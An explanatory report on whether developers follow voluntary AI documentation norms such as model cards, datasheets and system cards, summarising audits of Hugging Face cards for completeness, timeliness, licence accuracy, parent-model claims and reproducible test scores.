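# Do voluntary AI documentation norms get followed, and what would raise compliance?

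## What are AI documentation norms, and what counts as following them?

AI documentation norms are shared expectations about what a developer should publish alongside a model or dataset: how the developer made it, what it is for, how well it works and where it fails. They took their present form around 2018, when researchers, many of them at Google and Microsoft, proposed standard documents. Most developers have no legal duty to write these documents. Counts of how many do so anyway vary greatly depending on what counts as following the norm and whose releases are included.

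### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

A model card is a document that describes an AI model's purpose, training, evaluation, limits and licence. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one to two pages under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Model details include the version, the licence and an address for questions. Intended use includes the uses that the developer considers out of scope. Factors are anything that might affect how well the model works, such as the age of the person in a photograph, the camera or the lighting.

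The central part of the proposal is the quantitative analysis, in which Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results for each group instead of one average. They gave the example of a classifier that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. A single accuracy figure would have hidden how much its errors varied between groups. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong far more often than for other groups, and it missed many real smiles among men as a whole. They concluded that the classifier might be suitable for a task like finding cheerful pictures in an album, but perhaps not for use on a diverse public.

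The proposal does not require developers to reveal proprietary training techniques. Developers who cannot fully describe their training data can instead give basic details about its composition. A company that writes two vague sentences about its data therefore does not clearly violate the proposal.

For datasets, the corresponding document is the datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet of operating characteristics and test results with every component. They wrote more than fifty questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions include whether the people in the data consented and whether there are tasks the dataset should not be used for. When the researchers tried the questions on product teams at two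 large technology companies, the teams tended to skip the legal and ethical ones if they were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them among the others. The researchers also opposed automating the process, because they wanted dataset creators to think while answering.

Lighter versions of the datasheet followed. Google released a "data card", a shortened datasheet, with its Open Images dataset. The template in *Data Cards* (2022) has producers list only the suitable and unsuitable uses they know of, since nobody could list them all. On public hubs, the websites where anyone can upload and download models and datasets, these documents are usually called dataset cards.

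The term "system card" has changed meaning since it first appeared. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues at Meta (2022), proposed it as an overview of how a whole product's components fit together. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the same image classifier may help one product flag harmful posts and another recommend posts, so the public would learn little about either product from a card for the classifier alone. Meta's first system card covered how Instagram ranks posts.

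Today the term mostly means the long report on capabilities and safety tests that a large developer publishes with a major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, and most of it reports tests on matters ranging from biological weapons to performance on office work. The account of training data fills part of one page and identifies the sources only by broad kind, such as public web pages, private datasets and text generated by other models. That is little more than the minimum that Mitchell and colleagues allowed for a two-page card.

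### How a card works on Hugging Face

Most cards are much simpler than this. On Hugging Face, the largest public hub, each model has a repository, which is a folder of files with a record of changes. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards*, the card is the text file called README.md in that folder. The file starts with a block of metadata between two lines of three hyphens. Metadata here means facts in fixed fields that a computer can read, such as the language, the licence, the training datasets and the "base model" from which the developer started. The rest of the file is free text of any length.

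The Hub's software uses the metadata to display the licence, link the datasets and let visitors filter the catalogue. Three fields are enough to list a model called camembert-base as a French-language model under the MIT licence, with a dataset called Oscar as its training data. The text below the metadata appears on the model's page for people to read. Dataset cards work the same way, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards*.

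Many software libraries fill in metadata fields on the card during the upload, and for some models the Hub infers the task from a configuration file. A completed field can therefore be the software's output and not evidence that the developer documented the model carefully.

Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* covers the free text of a model card and divides the work among three roles: a developer who knows the training run, a "sociotechnic" such as a lawyer or ethicist who can judge bias and risk, and a project organiser who coordinates the document. A hobbyist has to fill all three roles. The template marks some sections as optional, including the training procedure and the societal impact assessment, but not those on out-of-scope use or on bias, risks and limitations. Even the unmarked sections are voluntary, though, because the whole card is. *Building a model card*, part of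 Hugging Face's course for developers, says that model cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

### Norms, conditions and mandates

Model cards on Hugging Face are a voluntary norm because the company recommends them and provides a template but lets uploaders decide whether to complete one.

A gatekeeper can go further by refusing something the discloser wants, such as publication or hosting, until it receives the disclosure. A journal that won't print a paper without a data availability statement is a gatekeeper. Hugging Face could become one by declining to host models that lack a model card.

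Mandates, which are disclosure duties set by law, cover few AI models. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act require disclosure of safety risks primarily for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations respectively, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Almost all models on public hubs were trained with far fewer operations.

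Among the leading AI developers, voluntary and legally required documentation are hard to tell apart. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic refers to a compliance framework that it wrote for the Californian and European rules. Some of the information in such a card may be there by custom and some because the law requires it, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to the voluntary norm.

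### Four tests of compliance

Following the norm can mean at least four things. *Presence* means a card exists. *Completeness* is the share of expected fields or sections that are filled in, whether or not the content is true or useful. *Timeliness* means the card was available when people began using the model and has been updated as the model changed. *Accuracy* means the card's contents are correct.

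An invented case shows how far these can come apart. A small company builds triage-mini, a model that sorts patients' messages to a clinic by urgency. It uploads the model on 3 March and adds this README on 20 April:

```
---
language: en
license: apache-2.0
base_model: example-org/small-encoder
---
triage-mini sorts patient messages by urgency.
Results: 94% accuracy.
Training data: more information needed.
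Limitations: more information needed.
```

The card passes a check for whether documentation exists, because a program that searches repositories for a file called README.md finds one here. It would pass even if the file contained only one word.

How complete the card is depends largely on the checklist. It has some content under three of Mitchell and colleagues' nine headings (model details, intended use and quantitative analyses). A program that counts any text after a label would also count the two placeholders, for a score of five. An auditor interested only in language, licence and base model would give the card full marks, but it fails by any standard that a clinic would care about.

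Real scores have the same weakness. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a tool that turns a hub repository into a machine-readable inventory of the model and scores it out of 100. In each of five categories the tool divides the number of fields present by the number expected and multiplies by a weight:

score for a category = (fields present ÷ fields expected) × weight

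The tool then adds up the category scores and deducts up to about a quarter if important fields are missing. Model-card content is worth 30 points. Required fields, such as the inventory's own serial number, are worth another 20, but the tool fills these in itself, so every repository gets those points even if its owner has written nothing. The tool found a description for nearly every model, but only 211 of 97,940 descriptions had any substance.

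Triage-mini fails on timeliness twice. For nearly seven weeks, people can download the model without a card. Then in August the company retrains it on messages from a hospital and replaces the files but not the README, so the 94% describes a model that is no longer there. Mitchell and colleagues asked for a new card with each release for this reason. Their second example is a classifier that scores how toxic online comments are. Its first version performed poorly on comments containing words like "gay" and "lesbian", while its fifth performed much more evenly, so a card for either version would mislead users of the other. An auditor who takes one snapshot of the hub in September will miss both of triage-mini's failures, though the dates in the repository's history would reveal them. Voluntary norms rarely set deadlines, so the auditor has to decide what counts as late.

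Accuracy is the hardest part to check. Suppose that some of the company's test messages were also in its training data, and that the model gets 81% right on new messages. Suppose also that the base model's owner forbids commercial use, so the company had no right to offer the permissive Apache licence. Readers couldn't learn either fact from the card, because finding out would require running the model on new data and tracing the licence back to its source.

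Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced model cards, wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and recommended outside audits as well. Gebru and colleagues, who introduced datasheets, likewise warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Errors can also be honest mistakes. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publishing it. Several figures had carried the wrong model's name, and the company had attributed a test result to the wrong setting. It listed the changes at the front of the document, which most uploaders don't do.

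A program can check whether documentation is present in millions of repositories in a few days, but an expert may need hours to check the accuracy of a single card, so large audits tend to measure only completeness. If a hub or a regulator rewards full fields and nobody checks their accuracy, developers may well enter inaccurate information in fields they would otherwise have left empty.

### Whose cards to count

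A compliance rate can also vary widely depending on whether it counts models or downloads. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 had a model card, or about 43% (the paper prints 44.2%, which does not match its own counts). The repositories with cards accounted for 90.5% of all downloads.

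Chae and colleagues found that 99.6% of the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026 had a card. Some of the difference between that figure and the 43% from a little over three years earlier may be real progress. But the two figures describe different populations, and popular models were already better documented in 2022.

Researchers usually have good reasons for excluding models from their samples, but the exclusions can remove most of them. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) began with 2,669,509 public models. Dropping those less than 180 days old left 1,935,844. Dropping those smaller than 300 mebibytes, since small repositories often held no model, left 967,002. Requiring at least two "likes" from users left 66,909, or 2.5% of the original. These filters made sense for a study of popularity, but using them to judge compliance would make the hub look better than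 it is, because Wu and colleagues also found that popular models have longer cards. Erfan and colleagues went from 2,942,466 models to 97,940 by keeping only those with more than 100 downloads, partly to focus on models that people reuse and partly because processing the rest would have cost too much.

The right denominator depends on the question. Counting all uploads suits the question of whether everyone who publishes follows the norm, but it includes many experiments and abandoned files that nobody was ever going to use. Weighting by downloads comes closer to what users encounter. Counting only the top 500 mostly tests established developers.

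Download counts are a rough guide to use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, notes that automated software tests and bots inflate the counts, especially for small models, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to many customers adds only one download. The report still finds the same trends in other usage data. Ranking models by likes gives a rather different order. In Wu and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between likes and downloads was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

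Clinical trials are a useful comparison because their reporting rules specify much of what AI norms leave open. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA) requires public posting of results for many trials. It defines which trials are covered, so researchers measuring compliance don't each have to decide which ones to count. A public registry lists trials whether or not their results have been posted, so missing results are visible. The rules also set a fixed deadline, which makes lateness easy to calculate, and hold a named party responsible for meeting it. Researchers have measured compliance for nearly two decades, before and after changes in the rules. The comparison is imperfect, partly because a trial finishes once, while a developer can replace a model's files at any time without notice.

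## How complete are model and dataset cards on public hubs?

About two-thirds of the models on Hugging Face have a card, but most cards contain little about the model's limits, risks or unsuitable uses. Heavily downloaded models are better documented, though how much better depends on how the auditor counts.

The newest count of the whole hub, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), covers public repositories created by the start of September 2026. It found a README file for 66.4% of 3,030,698 models and 71.1% of 1,028,533 datasets. The true shares are probably slightly higher, since some owners deleted or restricted their repositories before the researchers could fetch the cards. On Spaces, the part of the hub that hosts small applications, the figure was 99.5%, because an application won't run without a card containing its configuration.

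These are figures for presence only, so even an empty file counts as a card.

### A documentation score for 97,940 models

The largest attempt to measure what the cards contain is by Erfan and colleagues, who ran the inventory tool described earlier on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The average score was 54.31 out of 100, which sounds as if a typical model is about half documented. The averages for the five categories give a much worse picture:

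| Category | Average share of fields present | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% | 20 | 20.0 |
| Metadata about the inventory and the model's purpose | 40% | 20 | 8.0 |
| Basic facts (name, version, licence and so on) | 81.75% | 20 | 16.4 |
| Model-card content | 19.51% | 30 | 5.9 |
| External links | 68.02% | 10 | 6.8 |
| Total before penalties | | 100 | 57.0 |

The tool deducts 5% from the total if five or more "important" fields are missing, and 10% or 20% if several "critical" fields are missing. A 5% deduction lowers 57.0 to 54.2, very close to the reported average, so nearly every model seems to have received the 5% penalty and few or none the larger ones.

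Only about six of the 57 points come from the content of the model card. Every model gets much of the rest regardless of what its owner wrote, including the points for required fields that the tool fills in itself. Nearly every model has the same two of the five metadata fields and almost none has the other three, so the average is 40% with almost no variation. Two of the four kinds of external link lead back to the model's own page and files on the hub.

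The lowest score in the sample was 46.6, which is what a model gets if it is at the lowest observed level in every category (20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1 points, minus a 5% penalty). In practice, the scale starts at about 47, and the average model is less than eight points above that. The highest score was 68.7, shared by 269 models, many of them compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. No model in the sample had more than half of the model-card fields.

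Within the model-card category, the most common fields were two technical details about how a language model splits up text, which were present for about 60% of models. A program can read these details from configuration files. The training dataset was present for 39% of models, training settings for 25%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety risk assessment for 10%. Nineteen models had a figure for energy consumption.

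The tool recorded seven fields, including intended use, ethical considerations and metrics, as absent for every model. That can't accurately reflect what developers wrote, since researchers who read cards by hand find statements of intended use in many of them. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's extraction method may influence which fields appear. It probably misses intended use when a developer explains it in an ordinary paragraph. The 19.51% is therefore best understood as the share of expected information that this tool could recover, and a person reading the cards carefully would probably find more.

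The count of 211 meaningful descriptions needs the same caution. Erfan and colleagues counted descriptions that went beyond "placeholder content", which they don't define further. The placeholders are most likely stock text from the tool. A model can have a long, informative README while its inventory has a stock line in the description field. The figure is therefore good evidence that card text rarely makes it into machine-readable form, but the other 97,729 models may still have real descriptions elsewhere.

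### What the most popular cards contain

Nearly all of the 500 most-downloaded models that Chae and colleagues studied had a card, but fewer had an explicit licence (85.0%) or what the researchers call safety-specific fields (75.2%). Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists uses that the developer forbids.

The share of models with a usage policy would have nearly doubled if Chae and colleagues had counted Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. They left it out because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it.

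The figure for safety content is probably too high. Chae and colleagues searched for keywords in twelve categories of risk, and some of the keywords are very broad. Any word beginning with "capabilit" counts towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and the words "capabilities" and "availability" count towards information security. A card that mentions a model's reasoning capabilities would therefore count in both categories, which were the two most common, with 256 and 288 models. The researchers also complain that many safety sections consist of general warnings that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of what the developer tested or how the model failed.

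Reading cards by hand avoids the keyword problem. In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four people read the cards of 500 sentiment-analysis models, which label text as positive, negative or neutral. For each of 39 items in Hugging Face's template, the readers recorded whether the information was fully available, partly available or missing, and the majority decided. If a card named its training data outside the training-data section, the readers marked the item as partly available, so developers weren't penalised heavily for ignoring the template's layout.

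Information on bias, risks and limitations was still missing for 96% of the models, and information on out-of-scope uses was missing for 99%. About 68% had nothing on their training data and 85% had nothing on the training procedure.

This 96% is hard to compare with the 75.2% of Chae and colleagues because the two samples have little in common, though both consist of 500 "most-downloaded" models. Kadasi and colleagues chose their 500 from only 1,207 sentiment models, and the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of all the downloads. The other 400 had almost no users, so the sample consists mostly of ordinary, little-used models that someone trained for one purpose and uploaded.

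A third study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), found much fuller cards. It graded 100 Hugging Face cards, chosen to cover a range of model types and sizes, on 11 subjects. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Around 65% mentioned safety evaluation and around 60% mentioned bias, though often only superficially. Only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning how one might understand the model's inner workings. Because the cards were chosen for variety, these percentages can't be generalized to the whole hub.

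The cards used 947 different section headings. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 headings, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A program that searches for a few expected headings will miss some of this material, which is another reason to think that automated audits understate what cards contain.

### Earlier audits and why the figures differ

In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) found that 39.62% of 55,280 models and 28.48% of 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face had non-empty cards in July 2022. Liang and colleagues' figure of 43% for models is from three months later.

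*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 14,011 of 24,065 datasets (58.2%) had a README in March 2023. But 6,578 of those files were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had any documentation. The documented datasets accounted for 95.0% of all downloads.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, considered all of Hugging Face when it had about 1.5 million models. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared 25 datasets from each of four hubs: Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UCI repository. Very few of the 100 datasets had more than half of the expected information. Hugging Face had the highest average and UCI the lowest, but the differences were small, so thin documentation is not unique to Hugging Face.

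| Audit | Data from | Sample | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 55,280 models, 6,758 datasets | Non-empty card | 39.6% of models, 28.5% of datasets |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 74,970 models | README file; keyword search for sections | 43% have a card; 17.4% of cards have a limitations section |
| Yang and colleagues | March 2023 | 24,065 datasets | Non-empty card; text in all five recommended sections | 30.9% have a card; all five sections in 86.0% of the top 100 cards and 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads |
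| Kadasi and colleagues | August 2024 | 500 sentiment-analysis models | Reading by hand, 39 items | 96% have nothing on bias, risks and limitations |
| Horwitz and colleagues | 2025 | About 1.5 million models | Any card | More than half have none |
| *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* | 2025 | 100 datasets on four hubs | Share of expected information present | Very few above 50% |
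| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 model cards | Three grades on 11 subjects | Over 90% cover architecture, about 60% cover bias |
| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most-downloaded models | Any card; safety keywords | 99.6% have a card, 75.2% safety content |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads | Fields that a tool could extract | 54.31 out of 100; 19.51% of model-card fields |
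| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | September 2026 | 3,030,698 models, 1,028,533 datasets | README file | 66.4% of models, 71.1% of datasets |

Only a few of these numbers measure the same thing at different dates. The share of models with a README rose from about 43% in October 2022 to 66.4% in September 2026, and the share of datasets with one rose from 58.2% in March 2023 to 71.1%, even as the numbers of models and datasets each grew about fortyfold. However, nearly half of the dataset READMEs were empty in 2023, and nobody has repeated the count of empty files for the whole hub. Comparing the 30.9% of datasets that had a non-empty README in 2023 with the 71.1% that had any README in 2026 would make the improvement look far larger than the evidence supports.

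The figures from Horwitz and colleagues are hard to reconcile with this trend. Their paper gives the share of models without a card as over 60% in some places and over 50% in another, and it cites earlier work for the higher figure. If either were right for 2025, the share with a card would have had to rise very quickly to reach two-thirds by September 2026. The count by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues is the better guide because they fetched the cards themselves and published the totals.

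Most of the remaining spread comes from the choice of sample. Licences show this well because most auditors look for them and each is a single fact. Chae and colleagues found an explicit licence for 85.0% of the top 500 models, and Erfan and colleagues found a licence for 73.1% of models with more than 100 downloads. Across the hub, Stalnaker and colleagues (cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues) found a machine-readable licence for 37.8% of models. Horwitz and colleagues report only 8%, though for "license details", which may be a stricter test. The dates and definitions differ, but the share falls each time the sample includes more obscure models.

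### The sections that developers leave empty

Despite these differences, the audits found largely the same gaps. Developers tend to describe how they built a model or what a dataset looks like, but leave out what might go wrong when someone uses it.

Of the 32,111 model cards that Liang and colleagues analysed, 74.3% had a training section, but only 17.4% had one on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Developers wrote few of the environmental sections themselves, since 542 of the 639 matched the stock text of two automatic model-building tools. Over the study period, the share of cards with a training section rose, while the share with a limitations section fell.

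Lang Oreamuno and colleagues compared a random sample of 378 model cards with the headings proposed by Mitchell and colleagues. Model details appeared in 93.7% of the cards. Ethical considerations appeared in one card (0.3%), and so did caveats and recommendations. About 52% of the cards had a heading for intended use, but 31% of all cards had the heading with nothing beneath it. Counting headings alone would therefore have more than doubled the apparent share of cards that explain what the model is for.

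Dataset cards have the same gap. In a sample of 321 cards, Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the items describing the dataset and its structure had content, against 17% of those on how the creators made it and 9% of those on considerations for using it. The considerations section covers social impact, bias and known limitations. Only 12% of the cards identified the people who had labelled the data. Popular datasets do only a little better on the considerations section. Yang and colleagues found that it made up 2.1% of the text in the cards of the 100 most-downloaded datasets. A more recent audit by Kapitsaki, which Mojica-Hanke and colleagues summarise, covered 11,682 popular dataset cards. Only 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations, and 3.47% described the source data.

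Part of the explanation is effort. Training settings already exist in a file, and software can copy them onto the card, whereas working out where a model fails requires new tests and some thought about who might use it. In a study of its users, which Liang and colleagues cite, Hugging Face found that the limitations and uses sections were the hardest to write. Incentives probably matter too, since a developer who wants people to adopt a model has little to gain from listing its faults.

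When developers include a limitations section, it is often fairly long. Liang and colleagues found that these sections averaged 151 words among the 1,000 most-downloaded models, close to the 168-word average for training sections. In the top 100 models, about 89% of limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production. Disclaimers protect the developer but don't help users predict which inputs will cause problems. About half of the sections discussed specific weaknesses of the data or the model.

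### Do popular models have fuller cards?

If users preferred well-documented models, developers would have a reason to write good cards even without a rule. Several audits find that card completeness correlates with popularity.

The gap between popular and unpopular repositories is widest for datasets. Yang and colleagues found text in all five recommended sections in 86.0% of cards for the 100 most-downloaded datasets, but in only 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. Both percentages leave out datasets with empty or missing cards, so the share of all undownloaded datasets with complete documentation must be even lower.

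Liang and colleagues found that model cards averaged 191 words overall, 384 among the top 1,000 models, and 521 among the top 100. In the top 100, 39% of cards had a limitations section, more than twice the overall rate. Among sentiment models, Kadasi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.619 between a model's rank by downloads and the share of card items that were fully available.

Chae and colleagues, however, found no relationship between a model's downloads and the number of safety and governance keywords in its card. Across their 500 models, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. They tried curves of several shapes, and none fitted. Well-known models from DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI appeared among both the sparsely and the extensively documented models.

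These results conflict less than they appear to. Yang and colleagues compared famous datasets with unused ones, and the sentiment models also ranged from heavily used to practically unused. Chae and colleagues looked only at the top 500 of more than two million models. All of those have plenty of users, and the difference between one million downloads and ten million may have little to do with how much care went into the card. The studies also used different measures, and a card can have every section filled in, with clear instructions and test results, but still contain few words about security or bias.

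Popularity probably helps to distinguish documented models from undocumented ones across the whole hub, but not good cards from mediocre ones among the most popular models. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found an intermediate result when they compared the more-downloaded and less-downloaded halves of their sample. The model cards differed significantly in five sections, mostly by a moderate amount, but the dataset cards did not differ significantly.

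Among the most popular models, the developer's identity is a better guide to what a card contains than the model's popularity. Chae and colleagues found that cards from the same company resembled one another, with many safety keywords in those from Meta and Google and few in those for Qwen models. A company's habits seem to determine what goes on the card, however successful the model becomes.

Cards also describe technical limitations more often when the model is connected to research. In the data of Erfan and colleagues, they did so for 49% of models that had both a link to a paper and a named dataset, and for 7% of models with neither. Among the models with both, cards described limitations far more often for those without a licence than for those with one (84% against 37%), perhaps because a large batch of unlicensed models shared the same card. Still, a team that has written a paper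 already has much of the material for a card, and its model may attract users for reasons unrelated to documentation.

That makes it hard to say what causes what. Good cards might attract users, or, as Kadasi and colleagues point out, success might persuade developers to improve their cards. Well-staffed teams might also produce better models and better cards. Researchers can't separate these explanations by counting cards, but they can by adding cards to existing models and tracking downloads.

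### An experiment with 42 models

In November 2022, Liang and colleagues sampled 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. All were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The new cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each.

The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart, the first for 26 models and the second for 16. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. Downloads on the hub rise and fall for many reasons, so they also followed 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They divided each model's weekly downloads by its own earlier average, which stopped the most popular models from dominating the result. The estimate is then a difference between two differences:

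effect of a card = change for models that got a card − change for comparison models

In the second batch, downloads of the models with new cards rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for the models with new cards and 2.4% for the comparison models, so the estimated effect was about -0.2 percentage points, which is effectively zero.

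Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving (24 November) fell within the three weeks after both uploads, and the same holiday applied to the comparison models. With only 16 models in the second batch, an unrelated surge of interest in one or two of them could account for a good part of the 29%. The researchers acknowledge that the samples were small and call for larger trials.

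The experiment therefore gives weak support to the idea that the hub's users reward documentation. The reward may be worthwhile for some models and absent for others, and a developer can't know in advance which. All 42 models were also already popular. For a model with a handful of downloads, even a 29% increase would mean very little, and these are the models that mostly lack cards. The hub could not easily write the missing cards itself. At 40 minutes each, cards for the roughly one million models that had no README in September 2026 would take about 680,000 hours.

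The experiment also did not test whether a frank account of a model's failures, the part of a card that matters most for safety, attracts users or drives them away. The researchers added whole cards at once, so they could not tell which parts users cared about. Some people may have downloaded a model because the card made clearer what it did or how to run it.

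## Is what the cards say accurate?

Many cards contain errors, and the best evidence concerns licences. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced the licences of 1,858 text datasets back to their creators, and their counts show fewer than half of the licence labels on Hugging Face were right. Researchers know much less about the accuracy of the rest of a card.

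An auditor can measure a card's completeness from the card alone, but needs other evidence to measure its accuracy. The auditor could check a licence against a notice on the dataset's original page. Checking a claim about which model the developer started from requires the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), which anyone can download from a public hub. Checking a claim about training data requires the developer's training records, which few developers publish.

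### Dataset licences

The Data Provenance Initiative brought together legal and machine-learning experts to audit datasets that developers use to fine-tune models, meaning to train an existing model further. For each dataset, annotators looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself and not just to the accompanying code. They then compared the result with the label on Hugging Face:

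| What the auditors found | Datasets | Label allows commercial use | Label restricts use | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 856 | 176 | 3 | 677 |
| Non-commercial or academic use only | 432 | 122 | 93 | 217 |
| No licence for the data | 570 | 164 | 11 | 395 |
| Total | 1,858 | 462 | 107 | 1,289 |

Longpre and colleagues report that 66% of the Hugging Face licences were in the wrong category, but about three-quarters of those mismatches were missing labels. Of the 569 datasets that had a label, 300 (53%) had the wrong one, and 286 of those wrong labels were more permissive than anything the auditors could find. A company that trusted all 462 commercial labels would have been right about only 176 datasets.

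The auditors think contributors often mistook a licence for code on GitHub for a licence for the data. Some of the errors are open to dispute because the auditors treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. Five large collections also supplied about nine-tenths of the datasets, so one repeated mistake could count many times.

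Sometimes a label is plainly false. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the copyright holders had granted no such rights.

### Licences that change along the way

A model's licence can also conflict with the licences of its training data. The card for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model used by 1,656 applications on GitHub, lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Of the 21 training datasets it names, nine have no licence and three have share-alike licences, which require adaptations to keep the same terms.

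Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. In 87,639 of them, all three had a recognisable licence, and 37.5% of those chains lost at least one type of licence along the way. Permissive licences were kept from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, and share-alike licences 4.7% of the time. These percentages are shares of chains, and a popular dataset appears in thousands of chains, so they don't measure the share of cards with an error.

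The error rate depends heavily on the auditor's rules. An earlier study by the same group, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found licence conflicts in 17.5% of 79,667 links from datasets to models and 35.5% of 362,424 links from models to applications. The rates were 12.1% and 3.2% under the European Commission's compatibility rules, and 1.4% and 1.1% under another research project's rules. Most of the conflicts between models and applications involved licences written for AI, which often forbid particular uses, and older rules don't cover these licences well.

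Both studies compare one self-reported label with another, and either label could be wrong. It is also unclear whether a model must inherit the licence of its training data. In the United States, that may depend on fair use, which courts decide case by case. A mismatch therefore gives a user a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model's card is wrong.

Permissive licences generally require anyone who passes the work on to include the full licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) ran a licence scanner on 4,077 models and 1,015 datasets with permissive labels, and found that 95.8% of the models and 96.5% of the datasets lacked this text. The labels may still be correct, but users of these repositories have only the metadata label to rely on.

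### Parent models

Hugging Face doesn't verify the "base model" field, but outsiders can often test it. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so they remain much closer to the parent's weights than to those of an unrelated model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that samples a small part of a model's weights and compares them with those of known models. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

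They tested the tool on 15 models whose publishers had documented the parentage elsewhere. It named the correct parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and it matched none of the 107 wrong pairings. The test was small and does not measure how often the field is wrong across the hub.

Outsiders have already caught some false claims this way. In 2024 they showed that the Llama3-V project was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Other cases remain in dispute. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's.

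Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another model's output. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) cleanly separates true descendants from distilled models. That helps establish ancestry, but it also means a distilled model looks unrelated to its teacher, so comparing weights won't show that a card has left the teacher out.

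### Test scores

Anyone with a model's weights can rerun a test if the developer has explained how they ran it, but few developers explain enough. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 5,079 published results on MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that 98% lacked at least one detail needed to rerun the test.

This problem undermines the most striking claim about false scores. Kadasi and colleagues state that about 88% of the developers of sentiment models overstated their models' performance. However, almost none of the cards specified the test data, so the researchers couldn't repeat the developers' tests and used three public datasets instead. They found that 88% of the models with a usable reported score did worse on those. A model that its developer tested on product reviews may do worse on tweets even if the developer reported the original result honestly.

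The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 hand-labelled Reddit comments. The average score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.74 on the cards. The human annotators often disagreed about these comments, so some of the drop reflects how hard they were to label. The results are good evidence that a score on a card may not carry over to a user's own data, but weak evidence of misreporting.

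Rerunning the original test can reveal mistakes. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) repeated fourteen tests from HELM, a public evaluation project, on three models. In one test, the official records for Pythia, an open language model, contained only empty answers, which had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced answers and scored slightly above zero. Such errors can spread because developers often copy scores for rival models. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that 22 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models took at least some comparison scores from other reports.

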